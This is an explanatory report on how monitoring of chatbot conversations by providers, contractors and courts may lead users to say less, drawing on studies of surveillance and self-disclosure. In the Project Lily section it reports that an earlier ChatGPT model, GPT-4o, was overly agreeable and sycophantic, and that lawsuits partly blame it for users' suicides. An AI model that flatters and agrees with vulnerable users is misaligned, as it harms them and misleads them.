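# How monitoring of private AI conversations changes what users say and what overseers learn

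## Who can read a conversation with an AI system

AI chatbots are programs that answer typed messages in ordinary language. The most widely used is OpenAI's ChatGPT, with more than 900 million users. Google's Gemini, Anthropic's Claude, xAI's Grok and the Chinese service DeepSeek work in much the same way. When a user types a message into an app or a web page, it goes to the provider, the company that runs the chatbot. A language model on the provider's servers writes a reply, and the provider stores the exchange. People use these services for homework and computer code, and also to discuss symptoms, debts, lawsuits and failing marriages. The law professor Christakis points out in *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?* (2026) that these conversations lack the professional secrecy that binds a doctor or a lawyer.

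Providers examine many of the conversations that users have with their AI systems. Monitoring means any examination of these conversations, by people or software, beyond producing the reply. An overseer is anyone who monitors conversations to find misuse, users in danger or faults in the model. This is usually the provider, but sometimes an outside evaluator or a public authority. Overseers depend on what users choose to type, so if people say less when they think somebody is reading, monitoring may reduce the information that overseers set out to collect.

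### From the user's screen to the reader

A recently divorced man might tell ChatGPT that he drinks a bottle of wine a night and that nobody at work knows.

Software is the first thing to examine a user's message, apart from the model that answers it. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation*, last updated in May 2026, lists classifiers (programs that sort text into categories, such as threats), reasoning models, blocklists and hash-matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of files already known to be illegal or forbidden. Anthropic runs specially trained versions of Claude over conversations as they happen, according to Christakis. It also summarizes the exchanges of a single account to catch things that no single message reveals, such as an automated influence campaign. When the software finds something, it flags the conversation for possible action or for a person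 to read.

OpenAI's staff may read what the software has flagged, which probably wouldn't include a remark about wine. They can then warn the user or restrict or close the account, and the user can appeal. If they see an imminent threat to other people, they may also report the user to the police on the company's own initiative, which is called a referral.

A person could read a conversation even if it contains nothing alarming and is never flagged, because providers also hire people to read ordinary conversations and rate the chatbot's replies. Engineers use these ratings to improve the model. Someone who has heard that OpenAI looks into threats of violence may not know that a contractor might be rating the advice he got about his drinking.

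As of early December 2026, OpenAI's help page for consumer services lists four reasons authorised staff and outside service providers may open user content: to investigate abuse or a security incident, to give support or fix faults, to handle legal matters, and to improve the company's models. Users can opt out only of the last. OpenAI also says that it limits access to people who need it and logs every access.

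Analysts want to know what the public uses chatbots for. Anthropic has built a tool, Clio, that groups and summarises conversations so that analysts do not have to read individual ones. A few other parties may have access simply because of where the data is stored. Christakis cites a list that the software company NordVPN drew up for ChatGPT. It includes Microsoft, as the cloud host, and the administrators of workplace accounts.

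### Courts and police

Courts can also order people and companies to hand over chat logs. In the United States, conversations with a chatbot generally lack the legal privilege that covers conversations with a lawyer, doctor or therapist. TechSpot's *Your ChatGPT conversations could end up in court, and they're not protected* summarises an August 2026 Washington Post review that found chatbot conversations in 12 public court cases over two years. The number is probably higher, since much evidence never becomes public.

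One of the 12 involved a teenager, R.K.C. in the court records, who sued Meta, Snap, TikTok and YouTube in 2023 over social media addiction. The companies' lawyers obtained his ChatGPT history and found that he had asked what his father meant by a remark about a possible million-dollar settlement. Mike Morgan, a partner at the law firm Morgan & Morgan, said the messages did not affect the outcome. He also said a fifteen-year-old may type things he would not tell a therapist or a parent, without realising that they could end up in an expert's report for the other side.

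Police often do not need the provider, because they find the conversations on a suspect's phone. TechSpot reports that OpenAI gave authorities data from more than 80 accounts in the second half of 2025, over four times as many as a year earlier. OpenAI has 900 million users, so this is about one account in ten million.

Civil litigation can reach far more conversations. In the copyright suit that The New York Times and other plaintiffs brought against OpenAI, a judge ordered the company to preserve chats that users had deleted or held in a temporary mode. OpenAI complied at once but did not publicly tell the affected users for more than three weeks, according to VentureBeat's *Sam Altman calls for AI privilege as OpenAI clarifies court order*. The newspaper later demanded 20 million conversations, which OpenAI attacked in *Fighting the New York Times’ invasion of user privacy* (2025). Because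 the plaintiffs wanted to see what the model had produced, users could not keep their conversations out of the case, even by deleting them.

### The rules of the main services

Stanford HAI's *Be Careful What You Tell Your AI Chatbot* (2025) reports that six large American providers use consumer conversations to train their models unless the user objects, and that some keep the data indefinitely. Anthropic adopted this training default only in September 2025. OpenAI confirms the default for its own service in *How your data is used to improve model performance*, updated in March 2026.

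Christakis recorded the rules of five services as they stood on 23 February 2026. The ChatGPT retention periods below are those OpenAI published in December.

| Service | Training on conversations | Opting out | How long the provider keeps them |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | On by default | A setting; chat history stays | Deleted chats: up to 30 days, longer for security or legal reasons or if already stripped of the link to the account. Temporary chats: up to 30 days |
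| Gemini | On while "Keep Activity" is on | Turning it off also stops the saving of chats | Up to 72 hours even with the setting off; chats that a reviewer has read, up to three years |
| Claude | On by default | A setting; chat history stays | Back-end copies: 30 days, or up to five years with training on. Flagged content: up to two years. Scores from safety software: up to seven |
| Grok | On by default | A setting; access stays | Deleted and private chats: about 30 days, with legal and safety exceptions |
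| DeepSeek | Permitted; the default is unclear | A stated right, with no clear path to it | No clear period for reviewed chats |

Several of these rules have exceptions that users are unlikely to guess. In ChatGPT and Grok, clicking thumbs-up or thumbs-down can allow the whole conversation to be used for training, even if the user has opted out. Anthropic may still use flagged conversations to train safety software after a user opts out, though deleting a conversation overrides the five-year period. Once Google's reviewers have read a conversation, Google keeps that copy for up to three years, even if the user deletes their activity. It detaches the copy from the account first, so the user can no longer access it.

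Google is the most candid of the five about human readers. Its privacy pages for Gemini ask people not to enter confidential information or "any data you wouldn't want a reviewer to see". Christakis found no equally direct warning at the other four in February. By December, OpenAI was asking users not to enter "sensitive information that you would not want reviewed or used", but only near the bottom of a help page that people must look up. Christakis doubts that warnings can work while the product keeps encouraging users to confide in it, and proposes a "Sealed Mode" for health and other sensitive subjects.

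### Project Lily

A 404 Media article published on 14 September 2026 shows how one of these clauses works in practice. In *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, Cox (2026) used leaked internal documents and real prompts to report that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors for a project known internally as Project Lily. Their job was to read a massive stream of ChatGPT users' messages, sometimes whole conversations, and to rate and criticise the chatbot's replies.

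The aim was to improve ChatGPT's answers. The documents show contractors training it not to present itself as human and to be less sycophantic, meaning less ready to flatter and agree. Reducing sycophancy is as much a matter of safety as of product quality. Plaintiffs in several lawsuits partly blame GPT-4o, an overly agreeable earlier model, for users' suicides. That fault would be hard to correct without looking at the kind of conversation in which it does harm, and those conversations are among the most private that people have.

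Contractors do not see usernames, but according to *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, 2026), they do see a summary of the user's "memories", the notes that ChatGPT carries over from earlier chats. The summary appears above the prompt and sometimes reveals what the person has used the chatbot for before and where they may live. In the divorced man's case, a contractor reading about the wine might also see his home town and last month's questions about custody.

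Before the text reaches a contractor, OpenAI runs it through Privacy Filter, a small model that finds and masks personal details. OpenAI released a public version on 22 April 2026, as Data Privacy and Security Insider noted, and uses an adapted version in its own work. The public model covers eight kinds of item: names, postal addresses, email addresses, phone numbers, web addresses, dates, account numbers, and secrets such as passwords. OpenAI reports that, on a standard test set, the model caught 98.04 per cent of what it should have masked, and that 94.04 per cent of what it masked needed masking.

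A long personal conversation may easily contain ten such items. If the filter missed each one independently at a rate of two in a hundred, about 18 per cent of conversations with ten items would reach a reader with at least one detail showing. Real chats may be harder or easier to filter than the test. OpenAI warns that the model can overlook uncommon identifiers and ambiguous references, that it can mask too little when it has little context, and that it is "not an anonymization tool". The company also acknowledged to Cox that sensitive details can still reach the contractors.

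A larger gap is that the list of eight doesn't include a diagnosis, an affair or a quarrel with an employer, so the filter would leave these in place even if it worked perfectly. It more or less has to keep such details, since nobody can judge a reply about drinking if every mention of drinking has been removed. Christakis notes more generally that cutting the link to an account lowers the risk of identification without removing it, because the story itself may contain facts that fit only one person.

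404 Media asked OpenAI where it told users that people may read their chats. The company did not answer, Constantin writes, but pointed to a help page after publication. Christakis had recorded months earlier that OpenAI's documents allow for review by staff and outside contractors, so the practice was not strictly secret. But someone who works with the prompts told Cox that users probably do not know that people read their chats. European law may require more than a help page. In September 2025 the EU's Court of Justice held that an organisation that collects people's data must inform them before passing the data on, even if the recipient cannot identify them.

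Anthropic confirmed to 404 Media that it also uses human review to improve its models. Constantin reports that it does so for users who have the relevant setting switched on, and that it removes account identifiers first. That setting, which Christakis describes, has been on by default since September 2025, so some of those users will have accepted the terms without changing the default. Two days after the 404 Media report, two ChatGPT users filed a proposed class action against OpenAI. They allege that the company misled them about how private their conversations were, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*.

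### Silence, restraint and moving elsewhere

When the divorced man told ChatGPT about the wine, that was self-disclosure, which means telling another party personal information about oneself. Suppose that he now reads about Project Lily. He had meant to ask whether it is dangerous to stop drinking suddenly, but he decides not to because a stranger might see the question. This is a chilling effect, in which people refrain from lawful speech, searching or disclosure because they feel watched. He had also been considering breaking into his former wife's email with the chatbot's help, but he gives up the idea because he expects OpenAI to notice. This is deterrence, in which people refrain from harmful conduct because they expect someone to catch them. He may instead take either request to a model that runs on his own laptop. This is displacement, which means moving a conversation to a service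 or setting where others are less likely to read it.

The chilling effect, deterrence and displacement look the same in OpenAI's records, because in each case a message fails to arrive, but they affect people very differently. The chilling effect keeps the man from getting an answer he needed. Deterrence protects his former wife from a break-in, whereas displacement may leave her just as exposed as before, with one fewer overseer able to notice. A provider that counts fewer bad requests after announcing stricter monitoring cannot tell from the count alone which of these effects the announcement had.

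Users adjust what they say to the monitoring they believe is happening. Project Lily's contractors were at work before 14 September, but users who didn't know about them had no reason to hold back. News of the project could change users' behaviour even if the contractors' work stayed the same. Users likewise had no reason to hold back during the weeks when OpenAI was keeping deleted chats under the court order but had not yet said so. A user who wrongly believes that the police read everything may also keep quiet about matters that no officer will ever see.

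It is hard to say how far users' beliefs about what happens to their conversations differ from what actually happens. Christakis knows of no large, nationally representative study of those beliefs, but cites a British study in which 76 per cent of participants lacked a basic understanding of the privacy risks. Users also cannot easily check what providers do. In *New study maps the privacy gap in consumer AI*, Christakis describes the protections as mostly "promise-based", meaning that they rely on policies and settings that users must take on trust and that providers can change. Christakis expects this uncertainty to lead some people to confide too much and others too little.

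When researchers tell participants in an experiment that someone is watching, they measure the effect of that belief. Comparing two services with different rules about who can read conversations may not measure this effect if the users of neither service have read the rules.

### What overseers want to know

Overseers monitor conversations for several purposes, and users' silence would hinder some more than others. Misuse, such as fraud or an influence campaign, may come from a handful of accounts, and the overseer has to find those accounts. People in danger are also few, and software can detect their despair only if they write about it. To find faulty model behaviour, such as flattery of a user who is losing touch with reality, reviewers need enough conversations of the relevant kind, but they don't need to know whose they are. To describe patterns of use, overseers need a representative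 sample of conversations.

The evidence therefore has to show whether people say less when they believe someone may read their conversations and, if so, which people and about what. It also has to show whether this withholding damages the information that overseers need. A large drop in what people say would not necessarily harm oversight. If a tenth of all users stopped asking about recipes, safety teams would lose nothing they need, but if the same number stopped talking about suicide, the loss would be grave even though the total volume of conversation would barely change.

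## Web searches and browsing when people are reminded of surveillance

On 6 June 2013 *The Guardian* and *The Washington Post* began to publish documents that Edward Snowden had taken from the US National Security Agency (NSA), where he worked as a contractor. Some described PRISM, a programme through which the agency obtained data from nine technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and Yahoo. A committee of the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe (PACE, 2015) concluded that American intelligence services and their European partners had systems to collect and store, on a massive scale, the content of communications and their metadata, including location.

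According to the NSA's slides, Google had been part of PRISM since January 2009, but its users did not learn about the programme until June 2013. The surveillance continued much as before after the news broke. Researchers could therefore compare what people looked up before and after the news and attribute any sudden change to it, provided nothing else important happened at the same time.

### Terrorism articles on Wikipedia

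Penney (2016), in *Chilling Effects*, counted the monthly views of 48 English Wikipedia articles from January 2012 to August 2014, about 81 million in total. The articles matched keywords that the US Department of Homeland Security files under terrorism when it monitors social media, such as "dirty bomb", "suicide attack" and "eco-terrorism". It is legal to read about these topics. Penney also asked 415 people, recruited through a website that pays for small online tasks, how likely they would be to avoid such topics if they knew the government was monitoring them. Their average answer was 2.62 on a scale from 1 to 5, below the midpoint of 3.

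Before June 2013 the articles drew about 2.78 million views a month, and afterwards about 2.25 million, a fall of 19 per cent. Averages like these can mislead, because anything in steady decline has a lower average after any date one cares to pick. Penney therefore used an interrupted time series, which fits one straight line to the months before an event and another to the months after it. The equation is:

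views = a + b × (months since the start) + c × (0 before the event, 1 after it) + d × (months since the event) + error

Here *a* is the starting level, *b* is the monthly growth before the event, *c* is the sudden jump or fall at the event, and *d* is the change in monthly growth afterward. The estimated effect is the gap between the second line and an extension of the first, so it depends on the assumption that the old trend would have continued.

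For all 48 articles, Penney found a sudden fall of 995,085 views, about a third of the total for May, and no significant change in growth. But the article on Hamas distorted these figures. It drew 928,533 views in November 2012 and 1.2 million in July 2014, when Israel and Hamas were fighting, compared with about 72,000 in an ordinary month. Because the July 2014 spike came near the end of a short series, it tilted the second trend line upwards. Without that article, the sudden fall was 693,617 views, just under 25 per cent, and growth of 41,421 views a month turned into a decline of 26,092 a month.

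English Wikipedia as a whole also lost 15 per cent of its views that June, whatever the cause, so about 10 points of the fall remain to be explained. Penney then ran the same analysis on groups of articles that should not worry readers who fear the NSA.

| Articles | Sudden change in June 2013 | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|
| 30 terrorism articles with the highest privacy ratings | −26% | Yes |
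| 23 on domestic security, mostly government agencies | −19% | No |
| 34 on infrastructure, such as bridges and power lines | −2% | No |
| All of English Wikipedia | −15% | Yes |

The infrastructure articles support Penney's interpretation well, but the security articles support it less clearly. Their 19 per cent fall was too erratic to be statistically significant, though that does not show it was smaller than the 26 per cent fall for terrorism articles. When Penney corrected for the tendency of neighbouring months to resemble each other, the falls became 7 per cent for security articles and 25 per cent for terrorism articles. The estimated drop specific to terrorism articles ranges from 7 to 24 percentage points, depending on the comparison and the method.

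Penney takes the downward slope after June 2013 as evidence of a long-term, perhaps permanent, chilling effect. The equation implies that by August 2014 the articles were getting about 1.6 million fewer views a month than the old trend would have given them, more than twice the initial shortfall. Fear of the NSA seems unlikely to have more than doubled in fourteen months. *The chilling effect of surveillance on Wikipedia readers* (2017), a review in The Signpost, the newspaper of Wikipedia's volunteers, notes that Penney's article counts covered only desktop computers at a time when readers were moving to phones, which could explain the growing shortfall. Penney's figures for Wikipedia as a whole covered every platform, so comparing the articles with them cannot correct for the move.

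Unlike a gradual shift to phones, news events might cause a sudden fall in June. Two bombs exploded at the Boston Marathon on 15 April 2013, seven weeks before the first Snowden stories. Interest in terrorism presumably rose that spring and then faded, while views of articles about bridges would not have risen with it. The Hamas article shows how strongly events can affect these counts.

Other evidence suggests the reaction was brief. Penney cites a study by Sören Preibusch of Microsoft Bing searches and use of the privacy browser Tor. It found that people changed their behaviour straight after the revelations, but the change "faded quickly".

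### Google searches

Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker studied Google searches, where a change in habits would show up before anyone reached Wikipedia. *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior* (2015) tracks 282 search terms week by week through 2013 in the United States and its ten largest trading partners. Some terms came from the Homeland Security list. Young people at a start-up incubator suggested others that might embarrass someone, and 50 came from Google's list of the year's top searches. Nearly 6,000 online raters judged how likely a term was to get them into trouble with the US government or with a friend.

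Penney compared each group of articles with its own past, whereas Marthews and Tucker compared searches for sensitive terms with searches for less sensitive ones in the same country and week, so that anything affecting all searches equally, such as a holiday, would cancel out. After the revelations, searches for terms with an above-average risk of trouble with the government fell by about two points relative to the others, on an index where the average was 13. Marthews and Tucker describe this decline as roughly 10 per cent. The decline was larger in the United States (3.3 points) than elsewhere (1.9). Searches for terms that might cause trouble with a friend fell by half a point outside the United States and did not clearly change inside it.

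An earlier version of the study, which Penney cites, put the fall at 5 per cent. The press reported this as Americans having stopped searching for forbidden words. StatsChat's *Who's afraid of the NSA?* (2014) called that a wild exaggeration of a "small but definite change". Marthews and Tucker later extended the study to 41 countries. They again found significant declines in searches that were sensitive for personal or government reasons, according to the research review in Festic, Büchi and colleagues' *Dataveillance inhibits legitimate communication* (2026).

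Marthews and Tucker checked several other explanations. They ran the same calculation for June 2012 and found no fall, which is evidence against a regular summer dip in searches of this kind. To test whether a change to Google's software later in the year explained the effect, they kept only the five weeks on either side of 6 June 2013. In the United States the effect was nearly as large in those ten weeks as over the whole year, so it arrived quickly and seems to have lasted at least until December.

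They also adjusted for the number of news stories about Snowden and the NSA in each country and week, and their results did not change. This adjustment could not affect the American results, because all American search terms share the same number of stories in a given week and the model already corrected for each week separately. The stories were also about surveillance, not terrorism, so the check does not account for the aftermath of Boston. That aftermath may explain some of the American decline, but it cannot easily explain why people in other countries searched less for things they would hide from a friend.

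The choice of neutral terms may have exaggerated the gap a little. Google published its top searches in December 2013, and some were probably on the list because they had surged after June. The 2012 check would not catch this, since those terms were popular in 2013. But Marthews and Tucker show that searches for the sensitive terms fell in absolute terms, while searches for the other terms rose only slightly.

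Some people may have moved their searches elsewhere instead of giving them up. Traffic to DuckDuckGo, a search engine that promises not to track its users, jumped in June 2013, though by the end of the year it was still only 0.4 per cent of Google's. Sensitive searches are also a small part of all searching. If they made up 1 per cent of Google's traffic and fell by a tenth, the loss would be 0.1 per cent of that traffic, and DuckDuckGo could have absorbed all of it.

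### Why surveillance might make people hold back

Legal scholars and psychologists have offered several explanations for why people say or read less when they feel watched, and these explanations predict that people will avoid different things. The legal scholar Frederick Schauer argued in 1978 that people fear punishment and do not trust the courts to protect the innocent, in which case they would avoid whatever might look criminal. Penney doubts that this fully explains the Wikipedia figures, because there is little evidence that anyone has been prosecuted for reading an encyclopedia.

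Daniel Solove, another legal scholar, takes a broader view of what people may fear from surveillance. Officials could label them deviant, their records could leak, or someone could use the records for fraud or blackmail. Solove compares these diffuse risks to environmental pollution. The risks extend to merely embarrassing matters, which fits the decline in searches that Marthews and Tucker found outside the United States.

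The psychologists Gregory White and Philip Zimbardo proposed in 1975 that surveillance singles people out, and that in a threatening setting people would rather blend into the crowd, so they censor whatever might make them stand out. Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann's "spiral of silence" instead attributes self-censorship to fear of isolation among people who disagree. That fear depends on having an audience, so the theory applies better to a social media post than to a private search.

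Surveillance can also have the opposite effect. Reactance theory holds that people who feel their freedom is threatened may exercise it more. Festic and colleagues cite a survey of 504 people in Hong Kong before and after the national security law took effect. Opponents of the government were more afraid of the law, and this fear led them to guard their privacy more closely and become more politically active.

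Most of these theories require only that people believe someone may be watching. The philosopher Jeremy Bentham designed a prison, the panopticon, on this principle. The inmates could never tell whether a guard was looking at them, so they had to behave as if one always was.

### A randomised experiment in Switzerland

The Snowden revelations reached everyone at once, so there was no unexposed group for comparison. Festic and colleagues avoided this problem by reminding people of surveillance at randomly chosen times. They use "dataveillance" to mean the automated, continuous collection and analysis of people's online traces by states or companies. They preregistered the experiment, filing its design publicly in advance.

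The 827 participants were representative of internet users in German-speaking Switzerland by gender, age and education. Over six weeks in autumn 2023, they received 19 prompts on a phone or computer, each with a notification and a short news article on a sensitive topic such as online dating or health apps. At every prompt, each participant had a 70 per cent chance of getting a version that brought up surveillance. For example, one ordinary article reported on a new abortion ban in some American states. The surveillance version was about women who deleted their period-tracking apps because they feared the data could be used against them under the ban.

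Participants then said how comfortable they would feel sharing their opinion on the topic online. The researchers also invited them to search for information about it and, at some prompts, to answer a personal question. Participants were told that the study was about news consumption, and nobody in later discussion groups had guessed its real purpose.

Festic and colleagues mainly compared each participant's answers after an article about surveillance with their answers after an ordinary one. After the surveillance article, comfort with sharing opinions was 0.17 points lower on a five-point scale, the odds of searching were 13% lower, and the odds of disclosing personal information were 23% lower.

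Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not. If someone agrees to search on 60 per cent of occasions after an ordinary article, the odds are 60 to 40, or 1.5. Multiplying by the ratio of 0.87 gives odds of 1.305, or a chance of about 57 per cent. If the same person also answered personal questions 60 per cent of the time, the ratio of 0.77 would lower that rate to about 54 per cent.

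These are averages, and the estimated effect on sharing opinions ranged from a drop of about half a point for some participants to a rise of 0.17 for others. The researchers call the rise a "warming effect" and suggest reactance as a possible cause.

The articles barely changed how watched people felt. Ratings of statements such as "My every move is watched online" averaged 3.69 out of 5 after ordinary articles and 3.77 after articles about surveillance. Participants already felt watched before the experiment, so it measured the effect of one more reminder, not how they would behave if they felt unobserved.

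It is also unclear whether feeling watched caused the change in comfort with sharing opinions. Comfort moved by 0.17 points, at least twice as much as the feeling that was supposed to drive it. An article about women deleting their apps mentions surveillance, but it also describes a specific way data could hurt someone. Some participants may have held back because the topic now seemed dangerous, even if they felt no more observed than before. A scale of general beliefs about the internet may also not be sensitive enough to detect passing unease.

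Festic and colleagues also compared participants by the total number of reminders they had received. Those who had received more were less comfortable searching, but not clearly less comfortable sharing opinions or disclosing information. They conclude that chilling effects are mostly reactions to the immediate situation. But their design had little chance of detecting a cumulative effect. Each prompt had a 70 per cent chance of including a reminder, so nearly four in five people who answered all 19 prompts would get between 11 and 15 reminders. If each reminder had the effect measured within individuals, average comfort would differ by only about 0.04 points between people with 11 reminders and people with 15. That gap is very hard to detect when participants typically differed by some 0.8 points for reasons unrelated to the experiment.

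Some differences between groups of participants were larger than the effect of the articles. Women were 0.36 points less comfortable sharing opinions than men, and older and less educated participants were also less comfortable. The articles did not clearly affect these groups more than others, but their opinions were probably harder to find online even before any new reminder of surveillance.

### Comfort and behaviour

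People who tell a researcher they would feel uncomfortable posting an opinion may post it anyway. Penney cites many studies in which people said they were concerned about their privacy and then acted as if they weren't. The Swiss result for opinions is based only on what participants said they would feel, since nobody had to post anything.

The measures of searching and disclosure came closer to real behaviour. To count as comfortable with a search, participants had to carry it out and paste in a link to what they found. The personal questions were about facts, such as whether they had been vaccinated against Covid, and participants could decline by saying that they didn't feel comfortable answering online. But they were answering a university they trusted, in a study they had agreed to join. Some of the 33 who later joined discussion groups said that they held back more in everyday life.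 Festic and colleagues infer that the experiment underestimates the real effect. This is plausible, but it also relies on what people say about themselves.

Reports of holding back online vary widely. In a 2020 survey of Swiss internet users, between 20 and 45 per cent said they had held back, depending on the activity. Pacific Standard's *The Chilling Effect Is Real* describes a 2007 survey of Muslim Americans in which 70.7 per cent believed the government was monitoring Muslims' internet use, yet 89.1 per cent said they had changed nothing about their own. They may have had nothing to change, but people who think the government is watching them may also be reluctant to tell a stranger that they have started to hide things.

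Festic and colleagues' review includes two further experiments. Elizabeth Stoycheff (2023) showed 540 Americans websites with either a cookie notice (a sign of surveillance) or a content moderation notice (a sign of censorship). Both notices caused negative feelings, but only the cookie notice made people hold back. Stubenvoll and Binder (2024) gave Austrian students either facts about data collection or practical knowledge of how to protect their privacy. Neither changed the students' behaviour significantly, and those who had learned the facts reported fewer chilling effects over time.

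The null result came from 500 students, most of them women, and a comparison between groups of that size could easily miss an effect as small as the Swiss one. Even if the null result is correct, it is compatible with the Swiss one. A cookie notice appears just before a person acts, whereas a lesson gives people time to work out what happens to their data, which some may find less frightening than they had imagined. If this explains the difference, a warning beside a chatbot's text box would make people more guarded than the same information on a help page, even among users who had read both.

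### From a search box to a conversation

Some of these findings probably apply to conversations with AI systems. News alone changed what people searched for in 2013, and the report on Project Lily may have had a similar effect on ChatGPT's users. Google searches for sensitive terms declined while searches for neutral ones held steady, so a provider that looked only at its overall figures could easily miss such a reaction.

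The size of the effect is much less likely to carry over to AI conversations. A search is a few words long and doesn't reveal the reason for it. Someone who looks up "dirty bomb" may be a student, a novelist or a worried parent. In a conversation, people explain their reasons and add details about their lives, so they have more to fear if someone else reads it. But they also lose more by keeping quiet, because the advice they get depends on what they disclose. Someone can put off reading about terrorism, but a person who needs to know whether it is safe to stop drinking may decide to ask despite the monitoring.

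The watcher also differs between web searches and chatbot conversations. *The impact of online surveillance on behavior* (Marthews and Tucker, 2017) describes a driver who panics at the sight of a police car but hardly thinks about mass surveillance. The police car suggests that someone is interested in this driver in particular. Software that scans every message on ChatGPT resembles the mass surveillance revealed in 2013. A contractor who reads one person's whole conversation is closer to the police car, although the contractor does not know the person's name. Users might therefore react more strongly to human review than searchers did to the NSA. None of these studies tested this, which would require studying chatbot users.

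Penney could count page views, and Marthews and Tucker could count searches, because each either happens or does not. In a conversation, people can also hold back without leaving. A man who drinks a bottle of wine a night could still ask ChatGPT about alcohol, but say he is asking for a friend or claim to drink half as much.

OpenAI could run its own interrupted time series analysis around 14 September 2026, when 404 Media revealed Project Lily. It would need weekly counts of conversations about drinking and, for comparison, about a harmless topic such as recipes. Outsiders cannot run this test because these counts, unlike Wikipedia's page views, are not public. The counts would show OpenAI whether fewer people had brought up alcohol, but not whether those who still did had begun to lie about how much they drank.

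## Experiments on telling personal things to a machine or to a watching person

Survey researchers who ask about drinking, drugs and sex have long had to deal with answers that are not fully truthful. They have found that people admit more when they fill in a form alone than when an interviewer asks the same questions aloud. In experiments with virtual interviewers and chatbots, researchers can also keep the conversation the same and change only what people believe about who is listening.

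### Why people admit more to a form

*It's Only a Computer*, a 2014 conference paper by Gratch, Lucas and colleagues, reviews the survey research. People report more drinking, drug use and sexual partners on forms they complete themselves, and they are more willing to acknowledge an abortion. Researchers generally take the higher reports to be more honest. Few people would invent an abortion, though some may exaggerate their number of partners.

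Computers seem to strengthen the effect. In 1996 Weisband and Kiesler pooled the results of earlier studies and found that people disclosed more on computers than by traditional methods, especially about things that are illegal, unethical or stigmatised. They attributed this partly to "an illusion of privacy", a feeling that answers vanish into the machine, although somebody usually reads them afterwards.

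People may hold back in an interview because the interviewer is present, or because they believe someone is judging each answer as they give it. Turner and colleagues used a survey technique that removes the immediate judgement but keeps the interviewer in the room. The interviewer asks the question, and the respondent writes the answer on a separate sheet and seals it in an envelope. People answer more honestly this way, even though they know that someone will open the envelope later.

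S. Shyam Sundar's research suggests another reason that has less to do with embarrassment. People disclosed more to a chatbot than to a human because they assumed a machine handles information more securely, according to *Incorporating Different Verbal Cues to Improve Text-Based Computer-Delivered Health Messaging* (2024). Sundar calls this rule of thumb the machine heuristic. News that contractors read ChatGPT conversations would undermine it, even for users who don't care what a contractor thinks of them.

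### A virtual interviewer and an operator next door

Gale Lucas, a social psychologist at the University of Southern California, and her colleagues sought to isolate the effect of believing that someone is listening. They recruited 239 adults through Craigslist, an advertising site, and had each of them sit alone in a room and talk to SimSensei, an animated on-screen interviewer that nods, smiles and makes sympathetic remarks. It began with easy questions, such as where the person came from, then asked about sleep and other symptoms, and finished on a cheerful subject.

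The experimenters told some participants, chosen at random, that artificial intelligence ran the interviewer. They told the others that it was "like a puppet" and that a colleague in another room could see and hear them and would pick its replies from a recorded set. Both groups were told that the system preserved their anonymity. Regardless of what they were told, some participants got an automated interviewer and others got one controlled by a hidden operator, so the researchers could separate the effect of what participants believed from that of how the interviewer was actually controlled.

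Afterwards the participants filled in questionnaires. One measured their fear of disclosure with statements about being afraid that the interviewer would notice their shortcomings. Another measured impression management, the effort to look good to others, by counting claims too flattering to be likely. A third measured how easy they found the system to use.

| Average total score | Believed it was a computer | Believed it was a person | Actually automated | Actually a person |
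|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fear of disclosure | 16.5 | 18.6 | 18.0 | 17.2 |
| Impression management | 56.3 | 59.8 | 58.4 | 57.7 |
| Ease of use | 72.5 | 68.5 | 67.2 | 73.9 |

People who believed that a person was watching were more afraid and presented themselves more favourably. Whether a person or a program actually ran the interviewer made no clear difference to either score, although the automated version made more mistakes and people found it harder to use. This suggests that people's beliefs about being watched affected them more than who actually ran the interviewer.

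Psychologists usually express such differences in standard deviations, a measure of how far individuals typically spread around the average. Gratch and colleagues report an effect of 0.75 for fear, which would be large but is probably a mistake. Their test statistic (*F* = 4.90, *df* = 130) gives about 0.39 when calculated as twice the square root of *F*/*df*, a formula that reproduces their published effect sizes for ease of use. An effect of 0.39 means that a randomly chosen participant who believed there was an operator would be more fearful than one chosen from the other group about 61 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent if the belief made no difference. For impression management, the published effect is 0.37, and the result is right at the conventional threshold of statistical significance.

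The wording of the fear questionnaire may have added to the gap. Someone who thinks the interviewer is a program has little reason to agree that they feared it would notice their shortcomings, even if they withheld a lot. Neither questionnaire recorded what people disclosed in the interview, a limitation Gratch and colleagues acknowledge.

Lucas's journal article on the experiment, also from 2014, partly answers this objection with two measures that do not depend on what participants said about themselves. According to the USC Institute for Creative Technologies' *Dr. Gale Lucas's Human-AI Interaction Research Featured in Fast Company* (2025), people who believed a computer was interviewing them showed more sadness, which software detected from their facial expressions, and observers who rated the interviews judged them more willing to disclose. But people may hide a sad face from a camera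 and still describe their sadness in words, and most ChatGPT users only type.

The analysis also leaves out 94 of the 239 people recruited. The researchers discarded 21 sessions because the hidden operator had found out what the participant believed, and 9 because the software failed. They seem to have excluded the other 64 people for giving the wrong answer when asked who had controlled the interviewer. Random assignment makes two groups alike at the start, but removing the doubters may have made them differ. People who did not believe there was an operator next door may also have been less anxious than those who did.

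In the Daily Dot article *Study shows you're more honest with a virtual doctor*, Hatmaker went beyond what the experiment showed by writing that people are far more likely to confide in a virtual human than in a real one. Every participant in the experiment talked to the same virtual human, and nobody checked whether the answers were true.

### A listener now and a reader later

This design suits the question of human review much better than comparing a chatbot with a doctor, because only the belief in a human observer changes while the voice, face and questions stay the same. One participant said, "I would have said a lot more stuff if they weren't there." A ChatGPT user who had just read about Project Lily might hold back for the same reason.

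The operator next door was still a more vivid presence than a contractor. She could supposedly see the participant's face, hear every hesitation and choose what to say next, and the participant might have met her in the corridor afterwards. A contractor reads text, perhaps weeks later, without seeing a username. People were more candid with the envelope technique, where their answers were read later, which suggests that the delay matters. But those studies compared a later reader with a listening interviewer, not with no reader, so a later reader may still inhibit people somewhat.

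Other differences could make human review more inhibiting for ChatGPT users than the laboratory was for participants, who had one conversation about questions the researchers chose. Users may build up months of conversations, and some have reason to fear a court or an employer as well as a stranger's opinion.

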